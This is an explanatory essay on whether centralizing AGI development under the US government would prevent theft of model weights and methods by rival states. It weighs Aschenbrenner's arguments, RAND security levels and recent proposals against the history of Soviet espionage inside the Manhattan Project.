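# Whether centralizing AGI work under government would stop espionage by rivals

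## Why do some people think a government project would stop the spying?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisations trying hardest to build it are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known in the field as frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Since 2024 several writers on national security have urged the United States to replace the labs' competing efforts with a single national project that government would run or closely direct. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some of them want a centralized project for speed or safety, or because they do not want a chief executive to control what they regard as a weapon. They often also argue that only government can stop a rival state, above all China, from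 stealing AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of that argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He knew OpenAI's security practices firsthand and had criticised them in an internal memo while working there.

### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb Los Alamos made.

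The other target is the labs' algorithmic secrets, which are their unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models. RAND, an American research institute, calls them algorithmic insights. A thief may not need to steal a file, since a researcher can pass on many of the key ideas in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods would be equivalent to having ten times a rival's computing power, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times. His own range is 10 to 100 times. This advantage depends on American labs being years ahead if nothing leaks, which he expects but does not demonstrate.

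He thinks the secrets need protection before the weights do. In 2024 he wrote that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do China little good, but that the labs were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He most feared a later theft, in which China takes the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself and runs many copies of it to wipe out the American lead.

### The argument in four steps

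Aschenbrenner does not number his premises, but the reasoning runs like this:

1. Rival states will try to steal AGI, and will put their full strength into it once they see what it is worth.
2. Private companies cannot hold out against an effort of that size.
3. Government can hold out, or can at least come much closer.
4. The way to bring government's protection to bear is to gather the work into one centralized project.

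Rivals can be expected to try to spy on AGI work. Aschenbrenner points out that even without an AGI race to motivate them, states and lesser attackers have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, tampered with hardware supply chains and inserted malicious code into software updates that large technology companies use. He also believed in 2024 that China's leaders had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and that the heaviest attacks were therefore still to come.

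The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report published in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. According to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* in AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Distillation requires only access to the model's answers, so guards and background checks would do little to prevent it. A government project could prevent it by refusing to sell access.

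### How strong an attacker?

Whether companies can keep spies out depends on who is attacking and how high a priority the theft is. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, Sella Nevo and his colleagues at RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 is a lone amateur. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state service, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is a top service pursuing its highest priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

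Each class of attacker has a matching security level. A lab at SL1 should be able to stop an OC1 attacker, and so on up to SL5, which should stop the strongest states at full effort. RAND uses the same scale for algorithmic secrets, with insight security levels from ISL1 to ISL5. The top class is so hard to stop because it can do many things at once. AI Frontiers describes hackers working on the network while other officers recruit staff at every rank, a logistics team plants flaws in the hardware, and specialists infer information from the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

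Aschenbrenner's claim about companies is narrower than his rhetoric suggests. He denies that a company could withstand China's security ministry once stealing the weights became its top priority, which would be an OC5 attack on this scale. But he writes that companies could probably protect themselves against "more normal" economic espionage if they tried. His example is quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's talk with a competitor could destroy their advantage. He also thinks that only a few dozen people at a lab need the full details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and watch closely.

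### Companies that will not, and companies that cannot

In 2024 the labs were far from that standard. Aschenbrenner wrote that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of them, had rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a lab some chance against the most capable states.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI went further a year later. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) called every American frontier lab "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. In their earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This would be decisive evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the insiders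 are anonymous. The public cases they cite include deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These cases show determined Chinese spying on technology companies, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

Both works mix two explanations of this weakness that call for different remedies. One is that companies *will not* adopt tighter security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably know they are exposed and do not care, because tighter security could make them lose the race, though he said this was only his guess. Aschenbrenner calls it a tragedy of the commons. If one lab accepts measures that slow it by 10 per cent, it falls behind the others, although the country would be better off if all of them accepted the same delay. A rule that binds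 every lab would solve that problem without merging them.

The other explanation is that companies cannot stop the spying, whatever they spend, because the necessary powers belong to the state. The case for a government project depends on this explanation, and Aschenbrenner offers one estimate to support it. An unnamed "high-level security expert working in the field" judged that even after a complete private crash effort, China would still probably be able to steal the weights if it made them its first priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance to single digits would more or less require a government project.

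Aschenbrenner gives no method for this estimate. He does not say what period the percentage covers, which measures the expert had in mind for either effort, or how closely something would have to resemble a government project to count. The expert may well be right, but this is one person's judgement reported second-hand, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### What government is supposed to add

Government does have security powers that no company can fully match alone. It can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, station guards at data centres and call on the National Security Agency, whose staff know how state attacks work because they study and conduct them. Aschenbrenner would also have researchers work in SCIFs, the shielded, access-controlled facilities where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence.

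He concedes that government "does not have a perfect track record" on security. That understates the problem, since his own list of attacks by states and others includes the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme (one whose computers had no network connection to the outside) and the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Soviet spies also got inside the Manhattan Project, the model for his proposal. These failures don't show that companies would do better, but they do show that a government can have the right powers and still fail to keep attackers out.

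Harris and Harris, who favour much deeper government involvement, also raise a practical difficulty. American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which are open to tampering. Government ownership would not fix this, since a national project that bought from the existing supply chain could install the same components in its most secret building. Harris and Harris think the problem has remedies, with hard trade-offs, and that moving the manufacturing to the United States would take years.

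### Stop, delay or make costlier

People who say a government project would "stop" espionage may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Stopping theft means keeping the rival from ever getting the weights or the key methods, and even the expert's estimate falls short of that. Aschenbrenner's text leaves open whether "single digits" means the chance of theft per year or over the whole life of the project. At 8 per cent a year, the chance of at least one successful theft over five years would be about 34 per cent. If the chance were 8 per cent over the whole project, the defence would be far better.

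Much of Aschenbrenner's case depends only on delaying theft, so that what a rival gets is out of date or arrives too late to matter. He wants the United States to hold a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, so that it has time to make very powerful systems safe. A project that leaked everything after eighteen months would have failed to stop espionage, but it might still have given him most of what he wanted.

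Making theft harder forces the rival to commit more people and money, and take more risk, for each success. A lab that moves from SL3 to SL4 should defeat a standard operation with 100 people and $10 million. China could still mount an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion, but not against every target it wants to rob. Aschenbrenner relies on the same reasoning when he writes that American security "only" has to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making. Companies can make much of this improvement in security without a national project.

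### What "under government" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements:

- **State ownership.** Government owns the project, and the researchers work for it directly.
- **One merged contractor.** The labs combine into a single enterprise that may stay private on paper but works for the state.
- **Companies under state security rules.** The labs remain separate and go on competing, while government sets the security they must reach, vets their staff, tests their defences and punishes failures.

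*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a spectrum, with a single project under direct state control at the extreme end. It mentions a possible legal route, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers to compel private companies.

Aschenbrenner mostly expects the labs to merge into a government contractor. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of his essay on government's role, he says that the result need not be literal nationalization, though it might look like that. He imagines the labs more or less "voluntarily" joining a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and he compares the arrangement to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

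That comparison shows the weakest step in the argument, because Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate companies that compete for contracts while both doing classified work under government security rules. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production the state oversees. For most military technology, governments rely on a broad private industry and guard a smaller body of secret knowledge. So even if companies cannot protect AGI without the state, the state may not need to merge them. Aschenbrenner variously says that security needs "government help", extensive cooperation from the intelligence agencies, and a government project. The first two are compatible with several companies. The third depends on the claim that the state can protect one project better than several, which he mostly asserts without arguing for it.

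### Official proposals

The stated aim of the best-known official call for a project was to get to AGI first, and the call did not mention spies. It came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for, opened its list of recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of others in the defence supply system.

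Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", with the details left to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. The government could contract with several companies without merging them, so the recommendation does not clearly call for centralization. Harris and Harris still cite it among the growing calls for government to help secure AI research, though they leave open whether the state should nationalize the labs or put them under contract.

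Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked these forecasts in May 2026 and found that the labs had not voluntarily merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach also noted that some of the deadlines had yet to pass.

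In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", AFP reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the security agencies would get involved. But the force is a task force that coordinates federal efforts, though its name suggests a national project. It will not function as a research laboratory, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in Financial Express.

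Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would regulate companies. The bills would also ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, so they are at odds with a state race to build it. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

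In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights against theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks this could win votes from both parties. It would use the state's power to compel, which Aschenbrenner says companies lack, but leave the labs as separate firms.

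## How did Soviet spies get inside the Manhattan Project?

The US Army took over the atomic programme in 1942 and gave the Manhattan Project isolated sites, armed guards and its own counterintelligence force. At least four Soviet spies still worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and others worked in Tennessee, Illinois, New York and Canada. The Army and the FBI caught several during the war, but didn't discover the most damaging ones until after it ended.

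### The security system

Physicists began keeping atomic secrets before the Army arrived. In 1939 refugee scientists tried to persuade American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and by 1940 most had agreed to hold back sensitive papers. The programme's leaders chose the Army partly because they thought it could best enforce a "foolproof" security system in wartime, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

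General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, built that system on compartmentalization, dividing secret work so that each person learned only what they needed for their task. His officers split up the blueprints of the production plants and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, they gave workers at one plant a plausible but false account of what it made. When the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories needed to share results, a written agreement listed which subjects they could discuss and who could discuss them.

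Censors opened the mail at Los Alamos. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for accidental disclosures, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium. The project had eleven intelligence offices across the country. Its agents took undercover jobs in the laboratories and followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers.

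At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, and AI Frontiers writes that the FBI rigorously checked all of them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, however, employees went through a routine clearance, and investigators usually looked harder only when that check raised a doubt or left a gap. Scientists who had recently come from Axis territory were a typical case.

*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the Army's own history of the Manhattan Project records about 100 suspected cases of espionage, about 200 of sabotage and more than 1,500 leaks of classified information. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one case, agents investigated Protestant ministers in the South who were preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet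 from a Bible college in Chicago. These figures reflect the agents' workload and leave out any spies nobody suspected.

### What the Army and the FBI caught

Soviet intelligence had two competing services, the military GRU and the civilian service later known as the KGB. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the historian of Soviet espionage calls 1941 to 1943 "barren years" for the KGB inside the American project. The KGB badly wanted sources, but the scientists it approached turned it down or came under suspicion before they could help much.

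In 1943 Joseph Weinberg, a physicist on the project at Berkeley, described his work to a local Communist Party organizer, Steve Nelson, and handed over some notes. The FBI had bugged Nelson's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. In Chicago, FBI agents saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting Arthur Adams, whom they knew to be a GRU officer. Hiskey held a reserve commission from his student days, so the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. The National Counterintelligence Center tells what appears to be the same story without naming Hiskey, and adds that security officials seized highly classified papers from the man's baggage.

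No company could have bugged Nelson's house or sent Hiskey to Canada. These cases are good evidence that government has powers against spies that a private laboratory lacks.

These cases also show the limits of those powers. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) reports that the government did not prosecute Hiskey or Adams, partly because officials feared that arrests would publicize the bomb project. Haynes adds that counterintelligence officers care more about stopping a leak quickly than about building a criminal case. In both cases the FBI was already watching a known communist or Soviet officer when a project employee came to him, and a spy whose contacts nobody was watching had a much better chance of avoiding detection.

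### The spies they missed

**Klaus Fuchs** did the most damage. He was a German physicist who had fled to England because the Gestapo was targeting him for his work as a Communist Party activist. He joined Britain's atomic research and offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an online history from the US Department of Energy. Britain sent him to the United States in late 1943 with a group of British scientists, and the Americans accepted him on Britain's word.

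Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and developed the theory of the control system for the Oak Ridge plant. He then moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. Compartmentalization did little to limit what he saw, because the scientific staff had broader access than other employees. He attended meetings across the laboratory and knew something about every major part of its work, according to *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a study from the laboratory's archives.

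Fuchs passed detailed information on the bomb's design and data on enriching uranium to Harry Gold, an American chemist who carried it to the KGB. The two men lost touch in 1944 when Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and for months the KGB did not know where he was. It found him again when he visited his sister. Fuchs went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946, and confessed in January 1950.

**Theodore Hall** was a physics prodigy who had graduated from Harvard at 18. His professors recommended him to the project, although he was a communist and had been a labour organizer at college. He volunteered as a spy. While on leave in New York in the autumn of 1944, aged 19, he looked for a Soviet intelligence contact and had some trouble finding one.

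Hall gave the KGB information on uranium enrichment and on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. The KGB's New York office sent some of it to Moscow by coded cable. Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, a former KGB officer's notes from the agency's files, records Hall's reasons. He thought only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. But he expected other countries to have it anyway, so he wanted Moscow to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail the Soviets at a peace conference. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s.

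**David Greenglass**, a machinist and committed communist, served in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, which supplied the project with technically trained soldiers. The Army sent him first to Oak Ridge and then, in the summer of 1944, to Los Alamos. He made models of the explosive "lenses" that focused the blast in an implosion bomb, so he knew their shapes but not much of the physics behind them. His wife Ruth carried his information to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring of engineers and passed the information to the KGB. Greenglass also supplied a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. The FBI traced him through Gold in 1950.

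**George Koval** was an American whose communist parents had taken him to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU recruited him and sent him home to spy on industry. He used his real name, invented a story to cover the missing years and left the Moscow degree off his Army papers. After the Army drafted him, his high scores on its technical tests got him into an engineering course and then into the same detachment as Greenglass, which Haynes calls sheer luck.

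Koval worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio, and reported to the GRU until he left the Army in 1946. Exactly what he handed over is less clear. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched Adams's apartment in New York and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, which may have come from Koval. The GRU brought him back to Moscow in the 1940s, years before the FBI suspected he had been a spy.

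**Oscar Seborer** was not publicly known until Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. He was an electrical engineering student from a communist family in New York, and he too reached Oak Ridge and then Los Alamos through the Special Engineer Detachment. From December 1944 he worked in a group developing the electronics to fire the bomb's detonators. His contact was Isidore Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet Union's trading company in New York.

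Needleman later claimed that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 KGB message describes Seborer's ring as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have given more to the GRU before the KGB took over the ring, but the evidence is circumstantial. Carr reconstructs Seborer's access from job records and rates it about equal to Greenglass's and far below Fuchs's. Compartmentalization seems to have worked on the two technicians. But a laboratory security official conceded in 1956 that someone in Seborer's later division who knew a little nuclear physics could have worked out the principle of implosion.

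**Alan Nunn May** was a British physicist who worked on the Canadian side of the project, at a reactor in Chalk River, Ontario. Like Fuchs, he had come over with the British. He visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and once met Groves. In February 1945 he told Soviet intelligence what he had learned, and he also gave it 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk in Canada, defected later that year, and May's spying came to light in 1946.

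Three of these six men reached the project through the US Army's personnel system, two came from an allied government, and only Hall came through a university's recommendation. Russell McNutt also spied from inside a contractor. He was an engineer at Kellex, which designed much of Oak Ridge, and he gave the KGB plans of the plant. The KGB wanted him to move there, but he refused.

### Why Moscow wanted the same design twice

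The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. A simpler bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but the Soviets had trouble producing enough uranium-235 because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore. Plutonium was easier for them to make, but it does not work in the simpler bomb. Stealing the implosion design therefore helped them get around the Allies' control of uranium.

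Moscow also worried that the FBI might be feeding it false information, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several histories of the period. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. The essay argues that having the design from two spies, Fuchs and Hall, gave the leaders the confidence to copy it. The two men were at Los Alamos at the same time, but neither knew that the other was spying, so they were unlikely to have made the same mistake or been part of the same deception.

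Catching either man during the war could therefore have made the other's information less useful. A second source would also matter for some research secrets in an AGI project, since a rival relying on one informant might spend months testing a method that the informant had misunderstood. It would matter less for model weights, which a thief can test by running the model.

### A few spies and 10,000 pages

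Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which cites *Spies*, a 2009 history by Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev. That is enough to include detailed descriptions of machinery and plants as well as the main ideas.

The essay also says, without giving a source, that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees were Soviet spies. The claim is plausible, since it allows for up to 128 spies in a peak workforce of nearly 129,000, and historians appear to have identified, by name or codename, tens of sources at most. But the percentage understates the problem, because most of the workforce built or ran plants without knowing what they were for. The spies made up a much larger share of the people who had secrets worth stealing.

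### How Venona exposed them

In 1943 the US Army's codebreakers began a programme called Venona to read Soviet intelligence messages. It ran until 1980, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). The cables used codenames, so investigators had to identify spies by matching details in the cables with real people's movements and backgrounds.

By 1949 investigators had matched the Venona codenames "Charles" and "Rest" with Fuchs. MI5 officer James Skardon told Fuchs that the service was certain he had been spying, but did not reveal how it knew. He also let Fuchs believe that a confession might save his job at Britain's nuclear laboratory. Fuchs denied everything, then confessed after several interviews. He led the FBI to Gold, who led it to Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. Other Venona cables confirmed these links. The US government executed Rosenberg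 and his wife Ethel in 1953.

Hall escaped prosecution because he admitted nothing. The main evidence against him was decrypted Soviet cables, and the government was unwilling to reveal in open court that it could read them. His spying had apparently ended by then, and the FBI quietly dropped the matter, according to OSTI. The public learned about him only when the government released the cables in 1995.

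The Venona codebreakers never read the cable that described Seborer's ring, so they did not expose him. The FBI heard about him in the mid-1950s from Jack Childs, a senior American communist who was secretly its informant. Needleman had written Seborer's name on a piece of paper for Childs and then burned the paper. By then Seborer had left the country, and agents could not question people freely without endangering Childs. Seborer died in Moscow in 2015.

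The state carried out its threat of punishment against Greenglass, who received 15 years in prison, and the Rosenbergs, who were executed. But secrecy made the spies harder to punish as well as harder to find. The government let Hall go because prosecuting him could have exposed its codebreaking, and it held back from pursuing Seborer because that could have exposed an informant.

### Why the system failed

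Groves was willing to clear scientists whose loyalty was uncertain because he needed them to build the bomb. He recalled that every clearance decision had to serve the bomb's completion, because "speed of accomplishment was paramount". The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. His wife and brother had been communists, and he had given money to communist causes. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party and suggested replacing him as one option. Groves ordered his clearance the next month.

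As far as historians know, Oppenheimer rejected every Soviet approach. He reported one of them, though he was slow to name the friend involved and kept changing his story. The Army put great effort into watching Oppenheimer, who had conspicuous communist connections but seems not to have been a spy, while Fuchs and Hall spied undetected under him. A stricter rule against such connections might have excluded some of the spies, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the project's director.

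Britain was another weak point. Fuchs and May both arrived with British approval, so American vetting of them was only as good as Britain's. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister who oversaw atomic research, probably told Moscow about the bomb in September 1941. That was almost a year before the Army set up its part of the project, so Groves could not have prevented it.

The FBI and Army intelligence shared the job of catching spies, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes them as mutually hostile. In 1944 both were following Martin Kamen, a Berkeley chemist, without knowing about each other's surveillance. When he met a Soviet officer for lunch, Haynes says, the two teams ran into each other in the restaurant doorway. The duplicated work was wasteful, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry let the important spies escape. The FBI did warn the Army about Hiskey,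 and neither agency seems to have suspected Fuchs or Hall during the war. The Soviet services were no better coordinated. The KGB spent years trying to recruit Hiskey because the GRU had not told it that he already worked for the GRU.

### Germany, Congress and careless talk

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that wartime security had three main purposes: to keep out Axis spies, to keep out spies from allies such as the Soviet Union, and to stop American scientists, politicians and the public from learning what the project was. He thinks it failed to keep out allied spies but largely achieved the other two aims. Groves was particularly worried that Congress would discover how much the bomb cost and cut off the money, or investigate him after the war. He later told Congress that his security staff had focused more on preventing leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal people.

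Groves had a reason to say this, since it made the failure look like a choice of priorities. His agents did know of the danger, and they pursued Soviet spies at Berkeley and Chicago. Still, the caseload fits his account. Censoring newspapers and keeping most of Congress uninformed could do little to stop Fuchs, who already knew the secret and had a courier to pass it to.

Those measures did help against the Axis. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities caught most of its agents quickly and none got inside the project, according to OSTI. Two German agents landed in Maine from a submarine in November 1944, and the FBI caught both within a month. Historians disagree about whether they were after the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. German physicists heard rumours of an Allied bomb project but learned little more.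 Investigators found no proven case of enemy sabotage.

The same defences therefore kept out Germany but failed against the Soviet Union, which had a far larger network in the United States. Hundreds of Americans gave the Soviets secrets of various kinds during this period, and as an ally the Soviet Union could keep a large staff of diplomats and aid officials in the country. OSTI concludes that the project probably could not have prevented Soviet penetration, given the size of that network. On RAND's scale, the project would score well against Germany but badly against the Soviet Union.

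The defences also delayed Soviet spying. The KGB had little success inside the American project before 1944, although it knew from its sources in Britain what to look for. Even so, the stolen information probably helped the Soviet Union build a bomb at least a year sooner.

### Which of these problems would recur?

Communist sympathy was the most important cause specific to the period. Most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction, and many volunteered. China's government has no comparable following among American scientists. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that nationalism, money or a belief in open-source software could motivate AI spies instead. Nationalism motivated A. Q. Khan, who took nuclear secrets for Pakistan. But the atomic cases can't show how likely these motives are to produce spies as well placed as Fuchs and as willing to take the risk.

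There is also no wartime draft now, so an AGI project would choose its own technicians. It would be more likely to notice a five-year gap in someone's past than the Army was with Koval. It would also need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which had to build factories.

The shortage of talent would be at least as serious. Judging by where they took their first degrees, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and AI Frontiers warns that completing background checks on many of them might be impossible. A project could turn them away, but foreign origin would have been a poor guide to loyalty at Los Alamos, where three of the four known spies were Americans. Mistaken suspicion can also do harm. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

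Compartmentalization would have the same problem. It limited what Greenglass and Seborer could see because their jobs were narrow. But someone has to understand how the parts fit together, and at Los Alamos Fuchs was one of those people. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that only a few dozen people at an AI lab would need to know a breakthrough in full, one spy among them could pass on everything that mattered.

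## How much time does theft save a rival that could get there anyway?

The value of a stolen secret is how much sooner the rival gets the technology than it would have without the secret. Historians know when the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb, but they have to estimate when it would have got one without espionage. They still disagree about that estimate, although they have far more evidence than the American officials who first tried to assess the damage.

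### How much sooner did the Soviet bomb come?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway wrote that the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. They had competent engineers and strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and by 1941 their physicists had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Holloway's dates imply that spying saved between 16 months and a little over three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which quotes him, says the estimate seems to be a subjective guess, though he has studied the Soviet programme more thoroughly than anyone else writing in English.

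American officials gave similar or slightly lower figures soon after Fuchs confessed. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The following April, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the saving at 18 months or more. The staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. The comparison is doubtful because the United States had a ready supply of uranium and the Soviet Union did not. The staff also blamed the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, although they had no proof that he passed on anything before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. They left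 out Hall, whose spying was not yet public.

William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, gave a much higher estimate. He believed that Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten, although he reported that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos spoke of at least one. Ten years looks far too long. In October 1946, before American intelligence suspected Fuchs, its analysts forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. They had very little evidence, so the forecast can't settle the matter, but it shows that informed people expected a Soviet bomb within a few years anyway.

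Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the Soviets saved any time. His *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) describes how laboriously they checked, rechecked and adapted what the spies sent. The Soviets' own secrecy added to the work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and they did the research independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

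But checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues in reply to Gordin. The Soviet project's leaders seem to have thought so. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

Fuchs also warned the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which is why plutonium does not work in the simpler type of bomb. They could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no samples of plutonium to test. Without his warning, they might have spent years planning such a bomb before learning that it would not work.

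Gordin concedes that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty", which could matter even if it didn't change the expected date of the bomb, because a government that knows it will soon have a weapon can plan around it. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses this case to argue that saving even two or three years may have changed the early Cold War. Stalin had other reasons, but the example shows why delaying a rival even briefly can be worthwhile.

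The spies would have saved more time if Moscow had acted on their information sooner. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Its report reached Moscow that October, but the Soviet government did not act on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 but did not make the bomb a crash programme until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, when Fuchs and Hall were already sending secrets from Los Alamos.

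### The uranium bottleneck

A bomb design is useless without fissile material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It had not prospected seriously, its known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and the mine it could use in Czechoslovakia would not yield much. It did not find large deposits until 1946, in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the bomb project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

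The Soviets may have saved almost as much time by finding uranium in Germany as they did from some of the stolen secrets. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist tracked down 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home. Khariton said that, according to Kurchatov, this saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. It may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year, because later stages had their own delays. Technical problems shut down the first Soviet plutonium production reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so even with the American design he was two years late.

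The uranium shortage made the stolen implosion design especially useful, because the design let the Soviets use plutonium instead. Their uranium enrichment went badly, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says their first bomb would have been the simpler uranium type if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier.

This allows a rough check on his estimate. Without the stolen design, the Soviets would have had to work out implosion themselves or wait for enriched uranium, which would have taken until 1951. The check is imperfect because the spies had also helped with enrichment, and because the Soviets might have put more effort into enrichment if they had not had a plutonium design to copy. Still, it gives a reason to think the theft saved a year or two rather than nothing.

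### What Washington published itself

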